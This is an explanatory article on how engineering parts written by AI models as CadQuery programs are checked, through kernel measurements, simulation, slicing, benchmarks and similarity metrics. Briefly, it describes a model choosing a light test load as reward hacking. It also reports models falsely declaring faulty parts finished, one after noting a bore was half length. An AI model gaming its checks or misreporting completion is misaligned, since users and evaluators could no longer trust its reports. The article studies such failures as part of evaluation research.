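# Rendering, simulation and fabrication as checks on engineering parts designed by AI models

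## From a written request to a part that can be checked

Computer-aided design (CAD) means describing a physical object in software precisely enough for a workshop or a 3D printer to make it. Most designers do this by drawing on a screen, but they can also write a short program, with instructions like "make a box this big" and "drill a hole there", that builds the part when someone runs it. Large language models can design parts this way because they are good at writing programs. In *Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (2026), an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, Kerry Stevenson considers this the most practical approach so far. He finds that it works surprisingly well for brackets, jigs, knobs and enclosures, at least some of the time.

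A model could also output a shape without a program that generates it. *P3D-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which had models write parts in four formats, gives the usual reason for preferring code: the text contains the dimensions, the construction steps and the division into parts, and anyone can rerun it with other numbers to get a new part.

Getting such a program to run is easier than getting it to produce a part that works. *CAD-bench* (2026), a set of 17 design tasks presented at a machine-learning workshop, includes a right-angle gearbox. AI agents produced a file that built in 96.9% of attempts but averaged 4.0% on the score for a working gearbox. People who build or train these systems therefore rely on verifiers, which are procedures that take a generated part and return a verdict or a score. A verifier may be a measurement in software, a simulated load, or a person measuring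 a printed part with a caliper.

Current models still often fail such checks. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 design tasks. The best as of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, earned 61% of the possible score. It scored 85% on rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, but only 40% on building a part from text and then a modified version of it. Across all 13 combinations, 30% of attempts scored zero.

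### A plate and its program

A small mounting plate is enough to show how the checks work. The request: a plate 80 × 40 × 6 mm with four 5 mm through holes, their centres 8 mm from the nearest edges. Bolts through the two holes near one short edge hold the plate to a wall, and the two holes near the other short edge carry a load. In CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, a model might answer with this:

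```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 80.0, 40.0, 6.0   # mm
hole_d, edge = 5.0, 8.0                      # mm

plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .rect(length - 2*edge, width - 2*edge, forConstruction=True)
    .vertices()
    .hole(hole_d)
)

plate.export("plate.step")
plate.export("plate.stl")
```

The program makes a box and selects its top face. On that face it draws a guide rectangle of 64 × 24 mm, which adds no material, and drills a hole through the plate at each of the rectangle's four corners. CadQuery's *Introduction* places the screw holes of a bearing block in the same way. The volume is easy to calculate by hand. The box is 80 × 40 × 6 = 19,200 mm³, and the four holes, each a cylinder of radius 2.5 mm and height 6 mm, remove about 471 mm³ in total, which leaves about 18,729 mm³.

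### What each step adds and loses

A written request goes through several translations before it becomes a physical plate. Each translation loses some information and adds new information, and an error can show up only at a stage where the information it concerns exists.

The model first translates the request into a program. The code above contains every dimension in the request but nothing about the wall, the bolts or the load, since a CAD program can record them only in a comment. It also lays the plate flat, centres it at the origin and gives it sharp corners, none of which the request specified. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a request lacks a dimension the program needs, models fine-tuned for CAD tend to invent one. A careful reader can spot a missing or contradictory dimension at this stage, before any geometry exists, with less effort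 than any later check will take.

Next, a geometry kernel, the library that turns modelling commands into exact shapes, executes the program. CadQuery uses the open-source kernel Open CASCADE. In its documentation, a vertex is a point, an edge is a piece of curve between two vertices, and a face is a piece of surface inside a loop of edges. A shell is a set of faces joined along their edges, and a solid is the closed region of space that shells enclose. Engineers call this a boundary representation, or B-rep. The plate's solid has ten faces, six flat and four cylindrical. The kernel stores each cylindrical face as a true cylinder with a radius of 2.5 mm, so anyone can measure it exactly, apart from rounding in the arithmetic.

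The first mechanical errors appear at this stage. The script may crash, a hole may miss the plate, or the part may come out in pieces. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a command to merge two bodies left two separate solids because the bodies did not touch. The solid also lacks the rules used to build it. The program can define a hole's position as the edge minus 8 mm, but the solid records only the resulting position. According to CadQuery's *Importing and Exporting Files*, only the Python script keeps the parameters; none of the library's export formats do. A STEP file, the usual format for exchanging solids between CAD systems, keeps the exact surfaces but not the rules that positioned them.

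For 3D printing and most display, software then covers the solid with a mesh of triangles, usually saved as an STL or 3MF file. The mesh reproduces flat faces exactly but only approximates curves. If the software draws each hole with 12 straight segments, the hole measures 4.83 mm across its flats instead of 5 mm, and the plate's volume rises to 18,750 mm³. By default, CadQuery limits the angle between neighbouring segments in STL files to 0.1 radian, which gives about 63 segments per circle and a hole of 4.99 mm. The error is therefore usually small, but it depends on a setting that isn't part of the design. An STL file also carries no unit of length, so a plate drawn in inches by mistake looks the same as one in millimetres until a later step depends on its size.

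From here the chain forks. Rendering, simulation and slicing each start from the solid or its mesh, and none of them needs the others.

A render is an image of the part, computed from its geometry for a chosen camera position and lighting. It doesn't show anything hidden from the camera, or absolute size unless someone adds a scale. Seen from above, a hole that stops 1 mm short of the far side looks much like a through hole. But a render can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a measurement for, such as a chair leg that points upwards. In a study by Yang and colleagues, a model scored renders of the strongest designer's work at about 0.8 out of 1 for resembling the right kind of object and about 0.35 for matching its geometry.

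Simulation adds back the half of the request that the program left out. To find the stress in the plate, an engineer has to specify the material, the faces that the wall and bolts hold still, and the force on the other faces. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) automates this. Its software exports the solid, locates the regions for supports and loads, fills the volume with small tetrahedra and computes how each one deforms (finite element analysis). This is the first check that can show that a part is too weak. It is also the first to show that an opening has removed the face where the load should act, because the software then has nowhere to apply the force.

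A slicer cuts the mesh into layers and writes the printer's movements. It adds the process settings, including the part's orientation, the layer height and how much of the interior the printer fills. At a layer height of 0.2 mm, the plate becomes 30 layers. It is easy to print lying flat, but if it stands on an edge, each hole has a small unsupported roof. Stevenson gives the example of an enclosure. For fused deposition modelling (FDM), in which a nozzle lays down melted plastic, it needs walls suited to the nozzle's width and chamfers in place of steep overhangs. For injection moulding, it needs draft angles and ribs instead. If the slicer is set to fill only a fifth of the interior, the printed part will differ from the solid plate used in the earlier stress calculation.

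Printing the part in real material introduces shrinkage, warping and imperfect bonds between layers. No one can find out whether a bolt fits through its hole until the part is printed.

### Turning the request into requirements

A verifier cannot work on a sentence, so someone has to break the sentence into statements that are true or false of a part. For the plate there are eight that matter, each with the cheapest check able to detect a violation:

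| Requirement | For the plate | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| One valid part | A single closed solid | Run the program, apply the kernel's validity check, count the solids |
| Overall dimensions | 80 × 40 × 6 mm | Bounding box of the solid |
| Holes | Four, 5 mm wide, right through | Number, radius and length of the cylindrical faces |
| Hole positions | Centres 8 mm from the nearest edges | Distance from each cylinder's axis to the side faces |
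| Strength | Holds the load at one end with the other end bolted | Beam formula for a plain plate; finite element analysis for shapes without one |
| Printability | Prints on an FDM machine | Minimum wall and hole sizes measured on the solid, then a slicer run |
| Fit with the mating part | Bolts pass, wall holes line up | Place models of bolts and wall in position and compute any overlap |
| Ease of later editing | Holes stay 8 mm from the edges when the length changes | Rerun the program with another length and repeat the position check |

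A volume check cannot replace the geometric rows. The volume of 18,729 depends on every dimension of the plate, but not on where the holes are. Moving all four holes 3 mm inwards leaves the volume unchanged, but the plate no longer fits the wall.

The check in the table measures from the plate's own edges, so it works wherever the plate sits. Benchmarks differ on whether position should count. *CAD-bench* gives a perfect cube in the wrong place a score of zero, because its task prescribes the place. Mallis and colleagues instead rotate and shift the correct part while developing their tests, so that the finished tests don't depend on its position. Both approaches are defensible, because coordinates matter for a part that must fit into an existing assembly but not for a loose plate.

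For printability, Singh and colleagues require walls at least 1 mm thick and holes that are at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their width. The plate passes easily, with 5.5 mm of material between each hole and the nearest edge, and holes 1.2 times as deep as they are wide. Singh and colleagues describe these rules as general screens that don't certify that the part can be manufactured. That seems right, since none of the rules depends on the part's orientation.

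The last row of the table concerns the program more than the part. Suppose the model had typed the hole centres as plain coordinates, 32 mm and 12 mm from the middle, instead of using the guide rectangle. The solid would be identical, and every geometric check would pass. But if a customer then asked for a plate 100 mm long, the holes would stay where they were, 18 mm from the short edges. Singh and colleagues test for this fault by rebuilding the part at several values of one named parameter and measuring it each time. The best of the eight models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 41% of the parts it could be scored on, and the worst on 6%. Those models are a generation or more behind the ones Chen and colleagues tested in September, so the rates today are probably higher.

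Some checks are gates, which a part must pass before any other score counts. Gates save the cost of simulating a part that is not a closed solid, and they stop a bad part from collecting points for its good features. Chen and colleagues, for instance, set the geometry score to zero when any side of the part's bounding box is off by 10% or more. *MUSE* (Dong, Li and Wu, 2026) applies its gates in sequence to 106 designs for furniture and similar products. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in its test, 77% of the programs ran, 69% also gave valid geometry, and the final score for function, manufacture and assembly was 52%. Singh and colleagues found a steeper drop with older models. Of 1,030 programs that ran and produced a valid solid, 58% broke at least one stated requirement.

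### Four sources of truth

Every check compares the part with a standard of correctness. Current benchmarks use four different standards, which can give different results for the same part.

One is a reference shape, a known correct geometry. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchCAD*, score generated programs by how much their solids overlap with such references. The comparison covers the whole shape, including features that nobody remembered to list, but it assumes there is only one right answer. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Text2CAD-Bench*, accept this assumption openly and write their descriptions so completely that, for a given text, "only one correct output exists", though few customers write such complete descriptions.

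A part can be checked against a list of required dimensions and properties, and any part that satisfies the list is acceptable, whatever its shape otherwise. Mallis and colleagues have a language model write the list as small yes-or-no programs, about 15 per request, using the request alone. The programs check the solid directly, for example whether it has exactly one body, whether it has five cylindrical faces, or whether the hole is centred. The model then revises these tests for up to four rounds, until the correct part passes and deliberately spoiled versions of it fail. A failed test comes with a reason, but the tests can't catch violations of requirements that the list omits. On spoiled parts that weren't used in the revision, the finished tests caught 73% when the request was loosely worded and 79% when it was detailed.

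A third source is a judge's opinion. Once a part has passed the gates in *MUSE*, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) compares line drawings of it with drawings of a reference design. It then answers six yes-or-no questions from a rubric written for that product, including whether the pieces can connect and whether the structure is robust. Dong and colleagues use drawings with hidden edges dashed, because ordinary renders distort perspective and hide the inside. A judge can assess qualities that have no formula, but its answer about strength is a guess, because it infers how forces would travel from the layout of the pieces and no stresses are computed.

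The last check is a functional test, in which the part has to do its job. FunCADBench, the benchmark in *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), runs each mechanism in a physics simulation and accepts any design that performs the requested function. The equivalent test for the plate is to bolt down one end and load the other.

Chen and colleagues check each part against both a reference shape and a list of named dimensions, and their published results show that the two checks can disagree widely. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 listed dimensions of a connector right but scored only 0.265 out of 1 for similarity to the reference. On a trussed plate with 86 dimensions, Claude Opus 5.5 had the fourth-best similarity score of all the systems, 0.445, but missed 12 dimensions, which reduced its total score to zero. It is hard to say which result for the connector is more reliable.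 The similarity score depends partly on how the part's surface is divided into faces, so the same geometry built another way can score lower, but the part may also have had a real fault that no listed dimension covered.

### What an incomplete request leaves undecidable

Suppose the request had been only "a plate with four holes, for hanging something on a wall". Comparison with a reference shape would fail nearly every good answer, because the request doesn't specify 80 × 40 × 6 mm. A checklist could include little beyond one solid and four holes. A judge would still give an opinion, but would base it on the judge's own idea of a typical plate. A functional test couldn't start, because the request doesn't give a load.

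Mallis and colleagues measured how much the choice of source matters. Five people judged 125 generated parts, and the researchers calculated how often each automatic score ranked an acceptable part above an unacceptable one, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers' own tests scored 0.85, a vision-language judge 0.68, and Chamfer distance (the average gap between the surfaces of the part and the reference) 0.67. The five people agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers had designed the tests that came out ahead, so the size of the lead is less certain than the lead itself.

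Even the full request for the plate has gaps, starting with the lack of a tolerance. Chen and colleagues accept any dimension within 1% by default, so a hole may measure 4.95 to 5.05 mm and the plate may be 80.7 mm long. A plate of that length would work on a bare wall but wouldn't fit in a slot cut for 80 mm. The request also doesn't specify the bolt. An M5 bolt is nominally 5 mm across and would probably bind in a printed 5 mm hole, while an M4 bolt would fit easily. Nor does the request give the material or the size and direction of the load, and without these "strong enough" has no definite meaning. Stevenson's list of what a good system would ask the customer covers most of these gaps: which process, which loads, which dimensions are fixed, and what tolerance.

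Yuan and colleagues built a system in which one model checks the request and sends the user all its questions in a single message, and another writes the program from the completed text. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the system cut the average Chamfer distance by 80% and the share of invalid parts from 4.8% to 0.9%. The experiment assumes that the user answers every clear question correctly. That is reasonable for the radius of a hole, but someone who wants a shelf to stay up may not know the load in newtons, so an engineer or the model has to choose it. A model that chooses its own test load can choose a light one. This would be a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

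## Running the program and measuring the solid

A script can make the first checks on a generated part without rendering or simulating it. The script runs the program, confirms that the result is one closed solid, and reads the solid's dimensions from the geometry kernel. For most parts this takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models build 13 kinds of mechanical part, such as flanges, bushings and brackets. Of 468 attempts, 151 failed. Of those failures, 95 produced no valid solid to measure. The other 56 produced valid solids with the wrong geometry, and detecting those errors required measuring the solids.

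### Running the code

A CadQuery program is ordinary Python, so it can delete files or loop forever. Evaluators therefore run it in a sandbox, a separate process with limited access to the rest of the machine, and stop it after a fixed time. Singh and colleagues also forbid programs to read files or use the network, and let them import only CadQuery and five standard Python modules. These restrictions stop a program from loading a finished part instead of building one.

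For *BenchCAD*, Zhang and colleagues put their own reference programs through a filter of this kind before publishing 17,900 of them. The filter rejects a program for any of four failures:

| Failure | What happens | How a plate program could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Parse or import error | Python can't read the program, or the program uses a CadQuery command that doesn't exist | A missing bracket, or `.drill()` where CadQuery has `.hole()` |
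| Runtime exception | A CadQuery command stops with an error | A hole diameter that works out negative, or an attempt to round circular edges before there are any |
| Timeout | The program is still running after 30 seconds | Unlikely for a plate; the usual cause is a badly posed sweep, or a union or cut of complicated shapes |
| Degenerate or inverted volume | The solid has a volume of at most a millionth of a cubic millimetre, or a transformation has turned it inside out | A cut larger than the plate, which leaves nothing |

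Programs that survived all four still went to a domain expert, who looked at renders of each part before it entered the dataset.

When a program crashes, it produces an error message that a model can use to fix the code. Mallis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a guide to CadQuery and one attempt at each detailed request, and 18.5% of its programs failed to run. When the model could read the errors and try again, every program ran. But the share of parts that passed every test rose only from 50.5% to 58%, which suggests that more than half of the repaired programs built the wrong part.

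A timeout is weaker evidence of a fault than a crash is. A correct part with a long screw thread might take 40 seconds to build, so it would fail *BenchCAD*'s filter but pass the 60-second limit that Rodrigues and colleagues use.

### Checking for one closed solid

Code that runs to the end can still produce a surface with a gap, or two bodies instead of the one requested. The kernel's validity check tests whether the faces, edges and vertices fit together properly. The script then counts the solids and checks that the volume is greater than zero.

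Singh and colleagues also export the solid to a STEP file, read the file back in, and make every later measurement on the copy, since a workshop can't use a solid that exists only in the program's memory. Only 43% of the 2,400 programs they collected passed this check. *PhyCAD* (2026), a method for training models on simulated loads, also exports the solid and reads it back in before comparing any dimensions.

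### Reading dimensions from the kernel

For the example plate, a few lines added to the program give all the measurements that matter:

```python
part = plate.val()
box = part.BoundingBox()

print(part.isValid(), plate.solids().size())   # True 1
print(box.xlen, box.ylen, box.zlen)            # 80, 40, 6
print(part.Volume())                           # about 18,729

for wall in plate.faces("%CYLINDER").vals():
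    rim = [e for e in wall.Edges() if e.geomType() == "CIRCLE"][0]
    centre = rim.arcCenter()
    print(2 * rim.radius(),                    # 5
          centre.x, centre.y,                  # 32 or -32, 12 or -12
          wall.BoundingBox().zlen)             # 6
```

The bounding box is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the part. The loop goes through the cylindrical faces and prints each hole's diameter, centre and length. The plate's sides lie 40 mm and 20 mm from its middle, so a hole centred at (32, 12) is 8 mm from each of the two nearest edges. The plate is 6 mm thick, so a hole 6 mm long goes right through it.

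A kernel sometimes stores one hole as two half-cylinders, so a script that counts cylindrical faces would find eight holes in the four-hole plate. Rodrigues and colleagues avoid this by grouping faces that lie on the same infinite cylinder and merging those that overlap along its axis. Faces that don't overlap stay separate, since they may be two bearing seats on one shaft. Rounded corners can also be miscounted as holes, because each one is a quarter-cylinder. Singh and colleagues exclude them by counting only internal cylindrical faces.

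Wall thickness is harder to measure because it isn't stored with any face. For the plate, it can be calculated from the figures the script just printed. For an irregular shape, a common method is to draw lines inward from many points on the surface and take the shortest distance to the other side. This can miss a thin spot between the lines. Singh and colleagues record wall thickness as unscorable when their software can't measure it reliably, so the part gets no credit for it.

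### Wrong plates that pass

The table shows how faulty versions of the plate fare:

| Plate | One valid solid, 80 × 40 × 6 mm? | Volume (mm³) | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 18,729 | |
| No holes | Yes | 19,200 (2.5% over) | Volume, or number of holes |
| One hole missing | Yes | 18,847 (0.6% over) | Number of holes |
| Holes 5 mm deep | Yes | 18,807 (0.4% over) | Length of holes |
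| Holes 3 mm too far in | Yes | 18,729 | Position of holes |
| Centimetres typed as millimetres | No, 8 × 4 × 0.6 mm | 18.7 | Bounding box |

Checking validity and the bounding box reveals only the last fault. A volume check reveals that all the holes are missing if the tolerance is tight enough. Rodrigues and colleagues accept any volume within 8%, which would let a solid block pass, and leave the holes to other checks. Applied to volume, the 1% tolerance that Chen and colleagues allow for dimensions would rule out the block but not a plate with one hole missing.

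Misplacing the holes leaves the part's volume unchanged but can shift its centre of mass. If all four holes are 3 mm too close to one end, the centre of mass moves 0.08 mm towards the other end, which the kernel can measure easily. If all four are too far inwards by the same amount, the centre of mass doesn't move.

In tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 designed a plate 8 mm thick with four holes only 5 mm deep, and the plate passed their original checks. They later added tests for hole length, the number of bodies and several other properties, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass.

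Partial credit can hide such faults again. *CAD-bench* includes deliberately spoiled parts to test its scoring. A flange missing all four bolt holes builds without trouble and scores 0.18 out of 1. A flange scores 0.80 when its bolt circle (the circle through the centres of the holes) is 1 mm too small, although its bolts may not line up with the mating part.

### A measurement needs a written dimension

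The kernel can measure a hole as 5 mm wide, but it has no record of the intended width. The request has to specify that width unambiguously.

One task in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues was unintentionally ambiguous. It asks for an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The grading program takes the 40 mm as the overall depth, including the wall. A co-author who had written neither the tasks nor the grader judged the parts blind and put the wall outside the base, for a depth of 48 mm. The kernel measured the depth exactly in both cases. Of the study's 31 "silent failures" (valid parts that the model declared finished but that failed at least one check), 13 come from this bracket.

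When a request gives no number, Singh and colleagues mark the requirement as unscorable. If they accepted whatever value the model chose, every missing dimension would pass automatically.

### False verdicts from tolerances, meshes and units

A kernel works with rounded numbers, and by default Open CASCADE treats points less than a ten-millionth of a millimetre apart as the same point. The kernel may report the plate's length as 80.0000002 mm, so a script that checks for exactly 80 would reject a correct plate. Mallis and colleagues tell the model that writes their tests to allow a margin proportional to the part's size. The kernel's own tolerance can also cause a false reject when two bodies should touch. If a rounding error in the program leaves them a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the kernel counts two solids, though a 3D printer would fuse them.

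The width of the tolerances seems to matter less than one might expect. Rodrigues and colleagues regraded their parts with every tolerance scaled up or down. Halving the tolerances changed no verdict. Among parts that models had built in a single attempt, silent failures fell from 22 to 15 at four times the published width and rose to 33 at a quarter of it. Most of the errors were large, such as a missing counterbore. The width would matter much more for a part that has to slide into another, where hundredths of a millimetre count.

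An exported mesh has no cylindrical faces, so the script finds no holes and fails a correct plate. Holes should therefore be measured on the solid. Mallis and colleagues note that bounding boxes, volumes, centres of mass and tests of whether a point lies inside the part still work on a mesh.

Unit errors are easy to catch when the request gives dimensions, as the last row of the table shows. For requests that give no sizes, Mallis and colleagues need tests that ignore scale, and such tests will accept parts with unit errors. The checking software can also contain unit errors. Singh and colleagues use centimetres for joint positions and millimetres for stress analysis in the same benchmark, and a script that confused the two would get lengths wrong by a factor of ten and fail good parts.

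### CADSmith's two loops

Measurements can also guide a model while it is still designing, as in *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026). In this system, Claude Sonnet turns the request into a plan with target dimensions, then writes a CadQuery program using excerpts from the library's documentation. Two nested correction loops follow.

The inner loop deals with crashes. The program has 60 seconds to run. If it fails, the model receives the code, the error message and notes on similar errors, and rewrites the program, up to three times.

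The outer loop starts once a program runs. The kernel computes the part's bounding box, volume and centre of mass, counts its faces, edges and vertices, and checks whether the solid is valid. Claude Opus, a stronger model than Sonnet, acts as judge and compares these results with the request, the code and three renders of the part. If Opus rejects the part, it explains what is wrong and Sonnet revises the program, up to five times. An invalid solid fails even if Opus passes it.

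Barkley and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests: 50 for basic shapes, 25 for engineering parts such as brackets and flanges, and 25 for more complex parts. They wrote a reference program for each request by hand. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, and by Chamfer distance, computed here from squared distances between nearest points.

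| Configuration | Programs that ran | Median IoU | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Sonnet, no checks | 95% | 0.8085 | 28.37 |
| Full system without renders | 99% | 0.9563 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.9629 | 0.74 |

The gains are large, but geometric feedback probably explains only some of them. The judge passed 88 of the 100 parts at the first check, so the outer loop changed at most 12. Most of the rise in median IoU must therefore come from the plan, the documentation and the repair of crashes. The outer loop's benefit appears in the mean Chamfer distance, which a few badly wrong parts can dominate.

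One faulty part, the frame of a four-rotor drone, passed every check on the first attempt, with an IoU of 0.985, although small gaps separated its arms from the central hub. CADSmith's measurements don't include the number of solids, which takes very little compute to count. If the gaps run all the way across, the count would have been five instead of one.

### Measuring with and without pictures

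The middle row of the table shows the results when the judge has measurements and code but no images. Removing the images did the most damage on the 25 complex parts, where the mean Chamfer distance rose from 1.42 to 49.68. Barkley and colleagues explain that a part can have a plausible volume and bounding box and still be the wrong shape. Their averages cast doubt on their finding that measurements are sufficient for the simpler parts. The overall mean of 18.19 implies a mean of about 8 on the 75 simpler parts, against 0.5 with images, so at least one of those also went badly wrong. Because the averages depend on so few parts, a repeat of the experiment might give quite different results. They also didn't test images without measurements, so the experiment can't show how much the measurements contribute.

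*TraceCAD* (2026), a system for repairing faulty CAD programs, likewise produced its weakest geometry in the variant tested without rendered images.

Images gave almost no benefit in two other experiments. Mallis and colleagues let GPT-5.2 revise its programs after reading error messages, and 48% of its parts for detailed requests passed every test. Adding four renders of each part raised this to 48.5%. For loosely worded requests, the figure was 69.5% with or without renders. In FunCADBench, where the designs are working mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues withheld all images from the designing model. Astra completed 20 of 46 mechanisms without images and 22 with them, while Grok completed 18 without and 19 with. Grok completed five mechanisms only with images and four only without, a difference that looks like chance.

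One possible explanation is the kind of measurement available. The FunCADBench designers could write their own geometric queries and run simulations. CADSmith's judge received a fixed list of numbers, none of which would change if the plate's four holes were moved inwards, so it would have to notice the error in the code or the renders. This doesn't explain the GPT-5.2 result, though, because that model received only error messages besides images and still gained almost nothing from the images.

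Mallis and colleagues improved results more by having the model write its own tests and print intermediate measurements. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pass rate on loosely worded requests rose from 71.5% to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the benchmark's tests, so some of the gain may come from its own tests checking the same things. GPT-5.2 improved only from 69.5% to 70%. Running the benchmark with GPT-5.2 cost about $6 with one attempt per request, $25 with error messages and $36 with tests and measurements.

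### Making the model look at its own measurements

A model might not use the measurements it receives. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave models one attempt with no feedback, 22 of 156 attempts were silent failures. They then ran each version of the program for the model and sent back the kernel's measurements, without the target values. They also did not accept "done" until the model had received the measurements for its final code. With these changes, silent failures fell to 5 of 156.

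The refusal seems to have been essential. Without the rule, models got the same figures but could change a program and declare it finished without having the new version measured. There were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the rule. That difference is just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models took the test without the rule three months later than the test with it. The rule had a much clearer effect on whether the models' claims to be done were correct, as 96% were with the rule and 68% without it.

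Even with the rule, the model itself compares the measurement with the requirement. DeepSeek V3.2 made a flanged bushing whose bore stopped after 15 of the required 30 mm, an error that a single line of code comparing the two numbers would have caught. The model received the measurement, noted that the bore was half the required length, and still declared the part done, with a stated confidence of 0.60.

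## Comparing the result with a reference shape

Measuring a part dimension by dimension requires someone to write down every dimension that matters. If a solid model of the correct part already exists, a script can instead lay the generated part over it and compute how much they differ. Benchmarks can do this because their builders have the correct parts, and systems that rebuild a CAD program from a scan can use the scan as the reference. But the comparison combines all the dimensions into one number, which small features such as holes and threads hardly affect.

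### The usual metrics

Intersection over union compares volumes:

```
IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)
```

Intersection over union (IoU) falls in proportion to the volume of material that is missing or in the wrong place. *TraceCAD* uses the geometry kernel to compute it on the exact solids. Many benchmarks instead fill both parts with small cubes, called voxels, and count them (voxel IoU).

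Chamfer distance compares surfaces. The script scatters points over both parts, giving sets X and Y, and finds the distance d from each point to the nearest point in the other set:

```
CD(X, Y) = mean of d(x, Y) over X  +  mean of d(y, X) over Y
```

Chamfer distance rises when a large area of surface moves slightly or a small area moves a long way. *TraceCAD* squares the distances, which gives large gaps more weight, and multiplies the result by 1,000. Other papers use different conventions, so Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable.

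Hausdorff distance uses the same points but keeps only the worst one:

```
HD(X, Y) = max( largest d(x, Y) over X,  largest d(y, X) over Y )
```

It shows how bad the worst fault is, but not how many faults there are.

A surface F-score combines precision and recall for points on the two surfaces. Precision P is the share of the generated part's points that lie within a set tolerance of the reference surface, and recall R is the share of the reference's points that lie within the same tolerance of the generated surface. The score is 2PR / (P + R). Extra material lowers P, and missing material lowers R.

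Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, show that IoU, Chamfer distance and the F-score are all versions of one calculation. Each takes every point of one shape, turns its distance from the other shape into a penalty ρ, and averages:

```
D(X→Y) = (1/μ(X)) ∫ ρ(d(x, Y)) dμ(x), over all x in X
```

X can be a solid, a surface or a set of curves, with dimension k of 3, 2 or 1, and μ is its volume, area or length. If a fault shrinks by a factor t, its effect on the score shrinks by t to the power k + q, where q is 1 when the penalty grows in proportion to distance and 0 when it is capped. The exponent is 3 for both IoU and Chamfer distance, so a blind hole half as wide and half as deep has an eighth of the effect. The exponent is 2 for the F-score, so the smaller hole has a quarter of the effect. Chen, Lu and colleagues checked this by filling in blind holes with radii from 1 to 16 mm,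 and all the measured exponents were within 0.2 of the predictions.

### What the plate's faults cost

If a model leaves out all four holes in the example plate, its part is the full box. The box contains the correct plate, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 18,729 / 19,200 = 0.975. If the holes are 4.5 mm wide instead of 5 mm, the part's volume is 18,818 mm³ and the IoU is 0.995.

The table adds some other faults. The distances assume exact surfaces and no squaring.

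| Fault | IoU | Chamfer distance (mm) | Hausdorff distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four holes missing | 0.975 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| One hole missing | 0.994 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Holes 4.5 mm wide | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Holes only 5 mm deep | 0.996 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| All four holes 3 mm out of place | 0.965 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| Plate 2 mm too long, holes correct | 0.975 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

Leaving out the holes lowers IoU no more than making the plate 2 mm too long. Putting the holes in the wrong place lowers it more than leaving them out, because each misplaced hole removes material that should be there and leaves the correct location filled. When it is unclear where a hole belongs, a model would therefore score better by omitting it. Hausdorff distance is the only one of the three measures that clearly distinguishes one missing hole from four slightly narrow ones, but it is 3 mm whether one hole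 is missing or all four.

*Arko-T* (2026), which presents a text-to-CAD model, calls Chamfer distance sensitive to a missing hole, while *BRepCLIP* (2026), which proposes a learned similarity score, calls it insensitive to such local features. Both descriptions can be true. The plate's missing holes change the distance, but by less than a tenth of a millimetre on a part 80 mm long. *Arko-T* also warns that both IoU and Chamfer distance can give good scores when features are absent.

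### Giving small features more weight

A hole takes up little volume but appears as a full circle on an engineering drawing, so the DrawScore metric compares drawings of the two parts. The kernel projects each part into front, top and right views, with visible and hidden lines, and the script computes an F-score over the length of the lines. A line that is off by a distance d gets the penalty 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is half a percent of the part's diagonal. The final score is the lowest of the three views' scores. In the top view of the plate, the four circles make up 63 of the 303 mm of line, so by this formula the plate without holes scores about 0.88.

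Chen, Lu and colleagues scored 1,188 parts made by AI agents. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 19% had a DrawScore below 0.95, but only 1.2% of the parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95 had an IoU below 0.95. Some of this asymmetry arises because 0.95 is much easier to reach on IoU than on DrawScore. DrawScore also has faults. Filling in the opening of a wheel changes the volume a great deal but leaves the circles in the drawing almost unchanged, and the hidden lines of a stepped bore can overlap so much that they no longer determine its shape.

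DrawScore needs no reference solid when the request is a drawing. Chen, Lu and colleagues had a model produce eight candidates for each of 20 parts, and for each part they kept the candidate that best matched the drawing. This raised the mean IoU only from 0.524 to 0.534, whereas always choosing the candidate with the highest IoU would have given 0.719.

Other benchmarks add a separate score for features. CADGenBench's *Metrics* gives an invalid part zero and any other part a weighted sum:

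```
score = 0.4 × shape + 0.4 × interface + 0.2 × topology
```

The interface score covers the places where the part meets other parts, so bolt holes can count for more than their share of the part's volume. For assemblies, Yang and colleagues pair each generated piece with a reference piece and count a match when the pair's F-score passes a threshold. With M matches among m generated and n reference pieces, precision is M/m, recall is M/n, and the score combines them as above. The strongest model scored only about 0.5.

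Any score based on overlap has trouble with features that have to be counted. Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) found that *CADENA*, their system for rebuilding CAD programs from meshes, often made gears with the wrong number of teeth. They explain that a gear with one tooth too few differs from the target by almost the same amount as a gear with the correct number. Such a gear would not give the intended ratio, and counting its teeth would reveal the fault.

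### Scaling, turning and sampling the parts

The script has to bring the two parts into a common coordinate frame before computing any of these scores. How it does this can hide a real fault or cause a correct part to fail.

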